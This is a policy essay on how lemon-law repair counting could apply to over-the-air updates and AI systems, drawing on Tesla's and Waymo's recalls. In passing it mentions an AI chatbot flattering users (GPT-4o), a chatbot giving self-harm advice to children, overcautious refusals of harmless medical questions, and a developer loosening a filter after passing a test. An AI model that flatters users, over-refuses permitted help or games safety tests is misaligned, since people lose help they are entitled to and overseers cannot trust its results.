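The Autopilot recall is the best example of a regulator checking a remote repair. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the agency had studied crashes, driver behaviour and the cars before Tesla filed the recall. Its investigation found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. NHTSA began meeting with Tesla about these concerns on October 16, 2023, about two months before the recall, according to its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). Tesla accepted that Autopilot's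 controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and promised an update with several parts.

On April 25, 2024, the agency opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall has worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives four reasons for concern:

- Tesla cars had been in 20 crashes after receiving the update.
- The agency's preliminary tests of updated cars had raised doubts.
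- Owners had to opt in to one part of the remedy, and a driver could easily reverse it.
- Tesla had sent out other updates that seemed to address the same problems, but had not made them part of the recall.

The 20 crashes prove little by themselves. About 1.8 million cars had the update by then, and without the miles driven on Autopilot before and after it, nobody can tell whether the crash rate rose or fell. The tests are better evidence. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) quotes the agency's finding that, with the car's camera obscured, it could not identify a difference in when the driver warnings began. A tester could establish in a few drives whether the update made the warnings start sooner.

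The opt-in setting creates a problem that mechanics rarely face, because an owner can't switch off a new steering motor from a menu. If the drivers most inclined to misuse Autopilot also leave the new setting off, the repair won't protect the people it is meant for. An AI developer would create the same problem by offering a stricter safety mode that teenagers could switch off.

NHTSA said it would consider why Tesla's other Autopilot updates were not part of the recall. If a manufacturer alone decides which updates are recall remedies, it also decides which failures are officially recognized. Still, Tesla may have had good reasons to keep improving Autopilot outside the recall, and a regulator would not want to discourage that.

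As of early December 2026, more than two and a half years later, NHTSA does not seem to have announced an outcome. A lemon-law remedy could hardly wait that long. Lemon laws count repairs so that customers can get a remedy without first proving exactly what went wrong, and an AI developer might replace its model several times during such a long investigation.

### When the repair takes something away

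Sometimes the easiest way to stop a failure is to remove the capability that causes it. In May 2019, after a parked Tesla caught fire in Hong Kong, the company sent Model S and Model X cars an update that changed how the battery charged. Tesla said it was acting "out of an abundance of caution" while it looked for the cause, and that the update would protect the battery and help it last longer.

Some owners then found that their cars no longer went as far on a full charge. One sued in federal court that August on behalf of the others, alleging slower charging and a loss of 20 to 40 miles of range. He claimed Tesla knew the batteries were defective and had limited them by software to avoid replacing them under warranty, at $20,000 to $25,000 each. Owners suspected they would have trouble proving the change from the dashboard, since a battery charged to the new, lower limit still read 100%.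 Tesla settled in 2021 for $1.5 million, including about $625 for each affected owner, so no court decided whether the limit was a legitimate repair.

If the batteries were at risk of fire, limiting them may have been the right immediate response, but the car would still have been worth less than the one the customer bought. Under a lemon law, an update that makes a car safer by cutting its range may only replace one impairment with another. It would be reasonable to treat such a limit as a temporary measure and not credit the manufacturer with a completed repair until it had restored the range or compensated the owner.

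AI developers will often face this choice. A chatbot that refuses to discuss illness will give no dangerous medical advice, but a patient who paid for help understanding test results loses that help. Checking for refusals of harmless requests would detect part of this loss. Developers should also have to disclose when they remove a whole function, because customers may blame themselves when a request that used to work fails. EU law already gives consumers some rights when an update makes a digital product worse.

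American owners have tried other laws, with mixed results. *Computers on Wheels* (2023), a note by the law firm Seyfarth, describes a proposed class settlement with Porsche owners over an allegedly botched update. It also describes a California ruling on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. In Seyfarth's reading, a manufacturer may escape claims under that law if it does not "blatantly misdescribe" its updates. This standard would do little to help Reyes, because the description "improvements and minor fixes" is too vague to be blatantly wrong.

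### Models that the customer never holds

A *hosted model* runs in the developer's data centre, and people use it over the internet. An expert could look for a version number in Reyes's car, but a chatbot user has nothing to inspect and usually can't refuse an update.

The developer can also change the hidden instructions, a filter or the model itself without announcing it. These changes can last only hours or days, as Grok's faulty instruction and the flattering version of GPT-4o did. Anyone who complained about them a month later was describing a system that no longer existed. A screenshot shows what the chatbot wrote, but not which model, instructions and filters produced it.

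Many developers let business customers choose a dated version of a model and keep using it until the developer retires it, which engineers call *pinning*. Pinning protects a bank from an unexpected change to its customer-service chatbot and gives a tester a stable version to examine. But a repair to the newest version doesn't reach people who use the bank's pinned one. The developer should not be able to declare a defect repaired while it still sells access to versions with that defect, unless it has told the customers using them and they have chosen to stay. The developer can also keep changing a filter applied to a pinned model, so two tests of the same version may give different results.

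Developers commonly release an update in stages, first to perhaps 1% of users and then to larger groups. This complicates the record because two children could ask the same question on the same afternoon and get different versions of the system. It also makes a repair much easier to evaluate, because users with and without the update can be compared over the same days, when a school holiday or a burst of publicity should affect both groups equally.

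The chatbot in the earlier example failed in 0.2% of its 500,000 daily conversations with children about self-harm. If the developer sends its repair to a random 1% of those users, about 5,000 relevant conversations a day will test it. A useless repair would produce about ten failures on the first day, while a repair that cut the failure rate tenfold would produce about one. A useless repair has roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing one failure or none, so a single day could provide strong evidence if reviewers can find the failures. The other 99% of children would still be using the dangerous version that day, so for a defect this serious the developer should keep the first stage short or switch the function off for everyone else.

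### Three ways to count

A lemon law could count every update as a repair attempt, count only the updates that the developer declares as fixes, or count every missed repair deadline. The table applies each rule to a developer that receives a detailed report of a serious defect and fails to repair it for 13 weeks, with a deadline every 45 days. All numbers are illustrative.

| What the developer does | Every update | Every declared fix | Every missed deadline |
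|---|---|---|---|
| Ships 13 weekly updates and declares two of them as fixes | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Ships the same updates but declares none of them as fixes | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Holds all its changes for one large update, declared as a fix | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ships 13 updates, two declared as fixes, but delays accepting the report for 30 days | 13 | 2 | 1, if the clock starts on acceptance |

If every update counted as a repair attempt, nobody would have to work out what the developer intended. But a new typeface would then count as a failed safety repair, and a developer that ships weekly would reach California's limit of four within a month. Developers would respond by combining changes into a few large updates, which would delay urgent repairs and make it harder to find the cause when an update broke something.

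Counting declared fixes is closest to existing car law, where the repair order identifies the problem the mechanic worked on. It fails because the developer writes the declaration, and could describe every change as a general improvement and never make an official repair attempt. The updates Tesla left out of its Autopilot recall show how this could happen even without bad faith. The rule would also penalise an honest developer for telling customers what it had tried to fix.

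Missed deadlines are the best basis for the count. The developer can ship one update or 50 without changing the total, so it has no reason to hold back a small repair or disguise its purpose. Doing nothing also adds to the count, as it should. The main objection is that cutting failures by 80% leaves a developer with the same count as ignoring the report. But lemon laws give no credit for effort either, and a regulator could consider partial progress when choosing the remedy.

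Developers can abuse deadlines too. The simplest method, shown in the last row of the table, is to dispute the report, so the deadline should also run from the date a usable report arrives. A developer could also install a strict filter just before the test and loosen it a week later when customers complained about refusals. If each return of the defect started a new count, the developer could do this indefinitely. Under such a rule, even Marcelino Oregel's count would have restarted each time his oil leak returned. A regression during the coverage period should therefore count as a failed attempt to repair the original defect.

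### What the records would have to contain

Even under a deadline rule, the developer would have to file a short record, in place of the repair order, for each update that could affect a listed safety-relevant behaviour. This invented example is for a repair to self-harm advice.

| Record | Example | What it would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | 7.3.1, covering the model, instructions and filters | Which system gave the dangerous answer |
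| Declared purpose | Repair of self-harm advice to minors, in response to report 412 | Whether the developer knew of the defect and tried to repair it |
| Dates | 1% of users on March 9, everyone on March 10 | Who had the repair on a given day |
| Test results | 3 failures in 5,000 unseen requests; refusals of harmless requests up by 0.4 percentage points | Whether the repair worked and what it cost other users |

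The developer should file the update's purpose before releasing it. Otherwise it could wait for the results, then describe the successes as repairs and the failures as routine maintenance. A false description would not lower the count under the deadline rule, but customers would still need an accurate one to know what had changed.

A version number is easy to reuse by mistake or on purpose. Software engineers usually guard against this with a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. The developer could give the regulator the hash on the day of release without handing over the model. The developer should also keep each version for as long as a claim might arise, so that a tester can run the one the customer complained about. Storing an old model costs little compared with serving it to the public.

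Car regulators outside the United States already require much of this. UN Regulation 156, which took effect in January 2021, covers vehicle software updates. The European Union has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Before they can sell a car there, manufacturers need *type approval*, a regulator's certificate that the vehicle's design meets the rules. The regulation requires them to keep a register of the approved software before and after each update, and to record the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, the vehicles it is meant for and confirmation that it passed their checks.

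For an over-the-air update, the manufacturer must also tell the vehicle's user what the update is for and how it will change the car's functions. Afterwards it must report whether the installation succeeded. Reyes would learn far more from this than from "improvements and minor fixes", but an update can install successfully without fixing the steering.

The regulation's identifier is less suitable for AI. Manufacturers can give the software behind each type of approval its own number, which an inspector can read from the car. They have to change the number only when an update requires a new or extended approval. Most AI systems have no type approval to extend, and a small change to a chatbot's instructions can alter its behaviour completely. An AI system's identifier would therefore have to change whenever the developer changed the model, the instructions or the filters, even if the developer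 expected no effect on safety.

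## Waymo's software repairs measured against lemon-law thresholds

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has left a better public record of its software repairs than any chatbot developer. Federal recall law requires it to tell NHTSA which software had a fault, what it changed and when the change reached its cars. Two of the reported faults, passing stopped school buses and driving into closed freeway lanes, came back after a repair.

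Nobody could bring a lemon-law claim over either fault, because Waymo owns the cars and its customers only buy rides. Applying California's thresholds is therefore a thought experiment that treats the fleet as a single car. This is reasonable for software because a fault in one copy is normally in all of them.

### School buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Waymo's software had a feature meant to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could wrongly classify a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive past the stop arm. Waymo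 reported that the feature had not caused this problem before the release.

This was a regression, and Waymo had sent it to much of the fleet by mid-September. The company dates the first known failure to September 22. That day in Atlanta, a Waymo drove around the front of a stopped bus and down its other side, close to children getting off. A media report of the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

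That month Waymo's engineers traced a rise in such incidents to the August release. On October 30 a company safety committee approved a *hotfix*, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule, which reached every affected car between November 5 and 17. The last car received the repair eight weeks after the first known failure.

*School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office, mentions a letter in which Austin's school district listed 19 violations. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving when buses pick up and drop off children. According to The Robot Report, five of the violations came after Waymo had assured the district that its updates would solve the problem. The cars in some of those cases may not have had the hotfix yet, since the company took 12 days to send it to the whole fleet. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall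 to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo thought its fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service.

On December 10 Waymo filed recall 25E084 for 3,067 vehicles. It reported no collisions and 12 citations, the last on November 14. The filing shows that Waymo had already updated all the vehicles, although Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) says the recall removed them from the road. By early January the Austin district's count had risen to 20.

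The failures continued. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils in Austin. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal crash investigators, the car then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Two days later, another Waymo passed an Austin bus on a special-needs route.

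On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the hotfix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo had finished the repair. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the agency has kept the total confidential. Press reports still give 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but the Austin figure dates from November 2025 and leaves out the January incidents.

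The fact that most incidents came after the hotfix is weaker evidence than it sounds. Cars with the fault had been on the road for about nine weeks before the hotfix was complete, while NHTSA may have counted incidents for almost a year afterwards. At a constant failure rate, well over half of the incidents would have come in the longer period.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports the same claim. If the claim is true and districts have not stopped issuing citations, it is good evidence that the problem is now much smaller. Waymo had been getting more than one citation a week in the autumn of 2025, so luck would be unlikely to explain over 20 school weeks without one.

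But the reply makes the November hotfix look worse. If the incidents stopped when the citations did, then most of the incidents in NHTSA's total occurred between mid-November and March, a period with only about 12 weeks of school. That would mean the hotfix hardly reduced the failure rate, and that most of the improvement came from later changes, which Waymo has not dated publicly.

### Freeway construction zones

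Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix, and five more such incidents occurred on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made what it called operational mitigations, including better awareness of planned closures. Waymo didn't say in its filing how long the restriction lasted or whether it applied outside Phoenix.

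On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where crews were working. Elliot Slade, a passenger quoted by The Washington Times (2026), said his car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. Waymo's safety committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and addressed the causes. The company told NHTSA that the software had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

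The resulting recall, 26E035, covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo submitted the first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on June 17, describing the remedy only in general terms and promising to update the filing. According to the amended version, sent on July 2, Waymo began installing new software on June 16, resumed freeway service on June 25 and finished the installation on June 29. The software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

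The failures recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries. On November 10, another Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

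California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues Waymo's permits for driverless cars, barred the company from the state's freeways starting November 11. The department didn't announce the ban until November 17, so some reports make it look as if it began later. Waymo also paused freeway driving in its other markets, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

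Later in November Waymo filed recall 26E086 for the closed-lane fault, along with a separate recall for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers reports that each recall covered 4,488 vehicles. One report cited in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives 3,871, probably by mistake, since that is the number in the June recall. Waymo had repaired the hand-signal fault before filing. On November 30 it was still working on the closed-lane fault, and its cars were still off the freeways.

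The table sets out both records. The suspended days in the last two rows apply only to freeways.

| Date of failure | Failure | Repair | Days suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 22 to November 14, 2025 | Cars stop or slow for school buses, then pass them | Software hotfix, November 5–17 | 0 |
| January 12 and 14, 2026 | Two more cars pass school buses in Austin | Later changes, dates not public | 0 |
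| April 11 and 19, 2026 | Six entries into construction zones in Phoenix | Operational changes | Not public |
| May 18, 2026 | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area | New software, June 16–29 | 37 |
| October 1 to November 9, 2026 | Eleven closed-lane incidents | None yet | 19 by November 30 |

### Counting the repairs

California's lemon law presumes that two failed repairs are enough for a buyback or replacement if a defect is likely to cause death or serious injury, and four otherwise. Waymo would presumably argue for four. In its school-bus filing, it stressed that there had been no collisions and that the sensors for avoiding pedestrians kept working while the cars passed the bus. But Reuters reported that one car in Austin drove on while a student was crossing the street, and a road crew in a closed lane has little protection besides cones. Car buyers don't have to wait for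 an injury before the two-repair limit applies, so that limit seems right for both faults.

Whether Waymo reached that limit depends on how one counts.

| Counting rule | Failed repairs, school buses | Failed repairs, freeways |
|---|---|---|
| A failure with a new cause is a new defect | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| The same behaviour is the same defect, but only software changes are repairs | 1 | 1 |
| The same behaviour is the same defect, and operational changes are repairs too | 1 | 2 |
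| Missed 45-day deadlines, plus any later regression | 1 or 2 | 2 |

The first rule would suit Waymo best, because the hotfix dealt with software that made cars move out of a bus's way, whereas on January 12 a person gave the car a wrong answer. An engineer would call those two problems, but both put a child stepping off the bus in the same danger. Waymo's recall filing described the defect as cars that stop or begin to stop for a school bus and then proceed too soon, which is what the car did on January 12.

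NHTSA also defined the problem by behaviour. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covered every case, whatever the reason, of a Waymo passing a bus that was loading or unloading or had its stop arm out. It defined the system to include related systems "on or off the vehicle", which would naturally include remote assistance. An AI lemon law should also define defects by behaviour and cover related systems. If a chatbot passes difficult conversations to human reviewers and a reviewer wrongly clears one, the developer shouldn't be able to call that a new defect.

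The freeway failures are harder to group. Waymo put the Phoenix and Bay Area incidents in one recall, so it would struggle to argue that they were different defects. It filed a new recall for the autumn incidents and described them as entries into closed lanes, but the California DMV called them "recurring incursions" into construction zones and compared them with the May 18 incidents. The DMV's reading seems better. The attempt to get past the police roadblock is a different failure, since there were no cones or closure signs to miss.

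If the freeway failures are one defect, whether Waymo's repairs reach a lemon-law threshold depends on how its April changes are counted. Those changes were operational, and the filing does not mention new driving software until June. NHTSA doesn't treat operational limits as a finished repair. In its June 17 letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the agency wrote that the remedy was still under development and that Waymo had restricted freeway driving in the interim.

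NHTSA took the same position on flooded roads. Waymo had found that its cars might slow but not stop for deep water on higher-speed roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). By April 20 it had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. NHTSA called these changes an "interim remedy" and told the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

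That is sensible for a restriction. If a mechanic tells Ana Reyes to leave her hatchback at home, he hasn't repaired its steering. But after the Phoenix incidents Waymo planned to lift its restriction once the operational changes were in place, and by May 18 its cars were driving into closed freeway lanes again. A company that restores a function after a failure tells the public that the function is safe again, and it shouldn't matter whether the company changed the code, a map or a procedure. Isuzu lost a similar argument in the *Oregel* case when it tried to count only the visits on which a dealer had replaced or adjusted a part. So restoring a function should count as a repair attempt, while switching it off should count only as downtime. On that view, the April changes were Waymo's first failed repair and the June software was its second.

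The deadline rule proposed for over-the-air updates gives the same total for freeways and doesn't require classifying the April changes. Counting from April 20, when Waymo began reviewing the Phoenix incidents, the first 45 days ended on June 4, before the new software existed. Waymo had apparently repaired the fault by the next deadline, July 19, but the autumn failures would count as a regression. For school buses, counting from the start of NHTSA's investigation, the second deadline would have been January 15, the day after the second January incident. Waymo hasn't published the failure rate needed to tell whether it missed one deadline or both.

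Counting recalls would not give an accurate count of repairs. The June freeway recall covers two rounds of changes, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns software that Waymo had begun replacing six months before it filed the report.

### Thirty-seven days without freeways

Waymo's cars stayed off the freeways for 37 days, from May 19 to June 25, which is a week longer than California's 30-day lemon-law limit. But they carried passengers on city streets throughout, so none of those days count toward the limit if a car is out of service only when nobody can use it at all.

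An AI lemon law would have to count by function, and by that count Waymo exceeded the limit in mid-June. It would have been odd to impose a buyback or withdrawal then, since the company was behaving cautiously and had just begun installing its repair. By the end of November, that month's ban had added another 19 days, for a total of 56, excluding the unknown number in April.

For school buses, the downtime count is zero under either reading because Waymo never suspended any operations. California's downtime rule would therefore penalise the company for taking its cars off the freeways but not for refusing to keep them away from school buses. Waymo's record is a real example of the incentive problem that a downtime rule creates for chatbots.

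The result reverses if every day from report to repair counts and unsafe days count triple. For the school-bus fault, 31 days passed between NHTSA's investigation on October 17 and the end of the hotfix on November 17. The cars kept driving near school buses throughout, so the total is 93, which generously assumes that the hotfix worked. The freeway fault had one unsafe day after the May incidents and 37 suspended days, for a total of 40. Only the school-bus repair would exceed the illustrative limit of 60.

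California's 18,000-mile limit would also work badly for robotaxis. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that Waymo had about 2,000 cars driving roughly two million miles a week in total. At that pace, an average car would reach the limit in 18 weeks. If a car was delivered in mid-September and a fault first appeared then, the coverage period would end by late January. NHTSA's fleet estimate was probably low, but even with the 3,067 vehicles in the recall, the period would last only about six months.

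### Miles and human drivers

Twelve citations is a small number for the distance Waymo drives. At two million miles a week, it covered about 18 million miles in the nine weeks before it finished the hotfix, or 1.5 million miles per citation. A person who drives 15,000 miles a year would take 100 years to drive 1.5 million miles.

Exposure should be measured in encounters with stopped school buses, not miles, because a car can only pass a stopped bus when it meets one. In December 2025, NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, but neither the agency nor the company seems to have published the answer. The eleven freeway incidents in less than six weeks amount to about one per million miles at Waymo's 2025 driving pace, but nobody outside the company knows how often its cars approached a closed lane and stayed out of it.

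This also makes it hard to tell when the June repair failed, and a single incident wouldn't prove that it had. The recall's list begins on October 1. If there were really no entries in the 14 weeks between June 25 and that date, the software may have worked at first and a later change may have undone the repair. More night-time roadworks or freeway trips in October could also explain the pattern.

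The incidents clustered, with five on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next often reads it correctly, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so a layout that misleads one can mislead every Waymo that arrives that night. The seven Bay Area entries are therefore weaker evidence of a high failure rate than seven separate mistakes would be, though they are more alarming to a road crew.

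Human drivers pass school buses too. Of the six vehicles that passed the Austin bus on January 12, one was a Waymo and the other five had human drivers. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall, but the filing doesn't give the figures. The company also says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers do, and a twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians.

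These comparisons with human drivers wouldn't help a carmaker in a lemon-law case. If Reyes's steering cuts out, the manufacturer can't defend itself by arguing that the average driver is more dangerous than the average steering fault, because the buyer is entitled to the car the warranty describes. Similarly, a driverless car that has stopped for a school bus should stay stopped.

Waymo's crash figures matter much more when a regulator chooses the remedy. Suppose the figures are right, and the authorities respond to the school-bus fault by taking every car off the road. Many passengers would then travel with human drivers, who injure more pedestrians and also illegally pass school buses. Keeping the cars away from buses at school hours, as the Austin district asked, would avoid most of that harm. NHTSA is also investigating a Waymo that struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica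 during drop-off, causing minor injuries. That incident didn't involve a school bus, so it doesn't add to the repair count, but it strengthens the case for restricting driverless cars around schools.

### What California did instead

The California DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them without counting the company's repairs or waiting for an injury. The cars could still use city streets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo has said it will keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

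In October 2023 the department suspended all the driverless permits of Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The order against Waymo is narrower, and it fits the evidence better than a full suspension would, because the recurring failures were on freeways.

The main change is who decides whether a repair has worked. Waymo's own committee restricted freeway driving in April and May, and Waymo resumed service in June once it was satisfied with its new software. After November 11, Waymo could no longer resume service in California on its own judgment, and it now bears the burden of proof.

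A repair count might have produced the same restriction sooner. If the first few October incidents were enough to show that the June software had failed, Waymo would have reached the limit of two repairs about a month before the ban. But a regulator can use an imminent-hazard rule after one terrible failure, while a lemon law would still require a second repair.

Neither a company nor the public can predict when a regulator will find an imminent hazard. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses for months, even after a hotfix and a recall, and no regulator seems to have barred them from driving at school hours. NHTSA asked whether Waymo would stop driving at those hours, and Waymo decided not to. With a fixed threshold, whether the cars had to stop would have depended less on which agency had the power to act and how willing it was to use it.

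The conditions for returning to the freeways are just as open-ended. Paoletto reports that Waymo will have to prove its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions, which covers more than the closed lanes. Neither the DMV's published statement nor Waymo's reply gives a maximum failure rate, a number of test miles or a date for a decision. The department could reopen the freeways to Waymo after a few weeks of good performance with specialists in the cars, or keep them closed for a year while Waymo tried to prove that its software could handle almost any road condition.

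## Refund and replacement for the individual customer

California's order kept Waymo's cars off the freeways without compensating passengers, whereas a lemon law compensates the owner but leaves other cars with the same fault on the road.

### What a car buyer gets back

The California Civil Code sets the refund at the price the buyer paid or still owes, including transport charges and any options the manufacturer installed. The manufacturer also pays sales tax, registration and other official fees, and incidental costs such as towing and rental cars. It doesn't have to pay for extras the dealer or buyer installed, such as a stereo. A newer provision, which FindLaw reproduces, also lets the manufacturer deduct the cost of service contracts and some other products that the buyer bought from third parties during the sale.

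The manufacturer can then subtract an allowance for use. California in effect assumes that the price of a car buys 120,000 miles, and it charges the buyer for the miles driven before the first repair visit for the fault:

> Offset = price × miles before the first repair visit ÷ 120,000

Suppose a car costs $48,000 and its owner first brings it in for repair at 12,000 miles. The offset is $48,000 × 12,000/120,000, or $4,800, which leaves a price refund of $43,200 before taxes and incidental costs. The state's jury instruction, in Justia's *CACI No. 3241. Restitution From Manufacturer* (2003), uses the same calculation.

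The offset doesn't count miles driven after the first repair visit. If the owner drives another 10,000 miles while four repairs fail, the offset is still $4,800, so the manufacturer can't reduce the refund by dragging out the repairs. The California Supreme Court's *Niedermeier v. FCA US LLC* describes the offset the same way.

California has no such fraction for other consumer goods. The manufacturer deducts the amount "directly attributable to use" before the buyer discovered the defect, and the two sides can dispute that amount. A lemon law for AI systems would lead to the same disputes unless the legislature chose a formula.

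A California buyer can always insist on a refund. If she prefers a replacement, it must be new and "substantially identical", with the usual warranties, and she owes the same allowance for use. Some manufacturers have opted into faster procedures. According to the California Department of Consumer Affairs' *New Lemon Law Procedures*, they must process an agreed refund or replacement within 30 days of receiving the buyer's signed release or face daily penalties.

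### Four customers of an AI system

Suppose three customers of a chatbot developer report a dangerous defect after four months, and the developer then misses two 45-day repair deadlines. By then, each has been a customer for about seven months. A fourth person paid $10,000 for a car's driving feature and first reports a dangerous fault in it at 12,000 miles. The table applies California's steps to all four, using invented figures.

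| Customer | Paid | Deduction for use before the report | Refund | What the refund leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free user | $0 | $0 | $0 | Everything |
| Subscriber at $20 a month | $140 | $80 | $60 | Time spent moving to another service |
| Business paying $2,000 a month | $14,000 | $8,000 | $6,000 | About $30,000 to rebuild its product on another model |
| Buyer of a $10,000 driving feature | $10,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 | Anything extra paid for a car that could run it |

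The formula depends on a purchase price, and free users haven't paid one. This is a serious gap because the people most at risk from a chatbot are often children, who are less likely than adults to pay for one. Emma, the 13-year-old in the suit against Google, used Gemini on a school Chromebook, so any refund would have gone to her school.

Free users would probably do better with a right to take their data elsewhere than with a fixed sum set by a legislature, and any of them could also bring a product liability claim for an injury. Paying $20 to each of 50 million users would cost the developer $1 billion, and most of the money would go to people who had never seen the dangerous behaviour. A fixed sum would also attract people who opened an account just to claim it.

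The subscriber's refund is small because a month's subscription has no life left when the month ends. The owner of the $48,000 car gets back 90% of the price because California assumes that 90% of the car's life was left. The fairest way to apply this to the subscription is for the developer to refund the three months of failed repairs but not the four months before the report, when the subscriber got what she paid for.

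A chatbot also has no equivalent of 120,000 miles, because it doesn't wear out and the developer decides when to retire it. A prepaid plan has a fixed length, so the offset can be based on that instead. If the subscriber had paid $200 for a year and reported the defect after four months, the offset would be $200 × 4/12, or about $67, and she would get back $133.

The business loses more than its fees. Suppose it built a tutoring app on the model, with 200 sets of instructions and test cases that its engineers tuned to that model's behavior. If each takes two hours to rework at $75 an hour, moving to another model costs $30,000, and the business may lose customers in the meantime. The closest precedent for reimbursing these costs is the part of a car refund that covers incidental costs such as towing. A developer would reasonably object that it can't know what a customer paying $2,000 a month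 has built. A cap of 12 months' fees, or $24,000, would cover most of the business's costs and give the developer a predictable limit.

California's lemon law also covers businesses with no more than five vehicles registered in the state, if the vehicle in question weighs under 10,000 pounds. An AI law could similarly cover small firms, perhaps defined by annual spending, and leave large ones to negotiate their own contracts.

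The formula works best for the driving feature, which has a single price and is installed in a car with an odometer. The difficulty is deciding how much of the car is defective. If the owner can switch the feature off and drive normally, a refund for the feature seems enough. If the same software also controls emergency braking, the whole car is unsafe, and a buyback would cover the feature as a manufacturer-installed option. A feature the owner downloaded a year after buying the car may not count as part of the car's price, so the law would have to cover it expressly.

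### What could replace a defective model

Replacing a car usually works because the defect is in that one car. If Ana Reyes's steering motor came from a bad batch, another hatchback will probably steer properly. A software fault is in every copy, though, so if the developer had to supply a "substantially identical" AI model, the customer would get the same defect again. The realistic replacements are an earlier version, a different model from the same developer, or a rival's service.

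An earlier version is the easiest replacement to provide, and it works well when an update introduced the defect. In 2025, OpenAI replaced a flattering version of GPT-4o by restoring the previous one. But an old version lacks the developer's later repairs, so the customer may exchange one danger for another. A different model from the same developer avoids that problem, though it may share the safeguards that failed.

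No lemon law requires a carmaker to buy its customer a competitor's car. The manufacturer refunds the money, and the customer looks for another car. The same approach seems right for AI systems, even though a rival's service may well be free of the defect. When Reuters tested Grok, for example, competing systems refused nearly all the requests that Grok accepted.

"Substantially identical" is therefore the wrong standard for a replacement. Regulation 2023/988, the EU's general product safety law, has a better one. In the European Union (2026) text, a company that offers to replace a recalled product must supply a safe one of the same type, with at least the same value and quality. California's wording doesn't mention safety, presumably because its drafters were thinking of faults in single cars. For an AI system, a comparable replacement could be one that meets four conditions:

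- It passes the independent test that the defective version failed, including the check for refusals of harmless requests.
- It does the customer's main tasks about as well, judged on a sample of past requests if the customer agrees to share them.
- It costs no more for the rest of the period the customer has paid for.
- It keeps the customer's saved work and any function the customer depends on, such as describing photographs to a blind user.

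It is hard for anyone but the customer to judge how well a replacement does the customer's tasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many users protested that the company restored the old model for subscribers within days. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but some people had grown attached to the way GPT-4o talked to them. The customer should therefore be able to refuse a replacement and take the refund, as car buyers can in California. If the developer could choose, it would nearly always offer another of its own models, because that costs it very little and keeps the customer subscribed.

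The episode also shows that customers' preferences are a poor guide to whether a replacement is safe, even though they are a good guide to whether it is comparable. GPT-4o had flattered users that spring, and some of them may have missed it partly for that reason.

Subscribers also lose something when they switch systems, although much less than firms do. A subscriber has saved conversations, personal instructions and perhaps a year of details the chatbot has stored about her. If she can't take them with her, she may stay with a system she knows to be dangerous, even if the developer offers her $60 to leave.

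### What EU consumers and cloud customers already have

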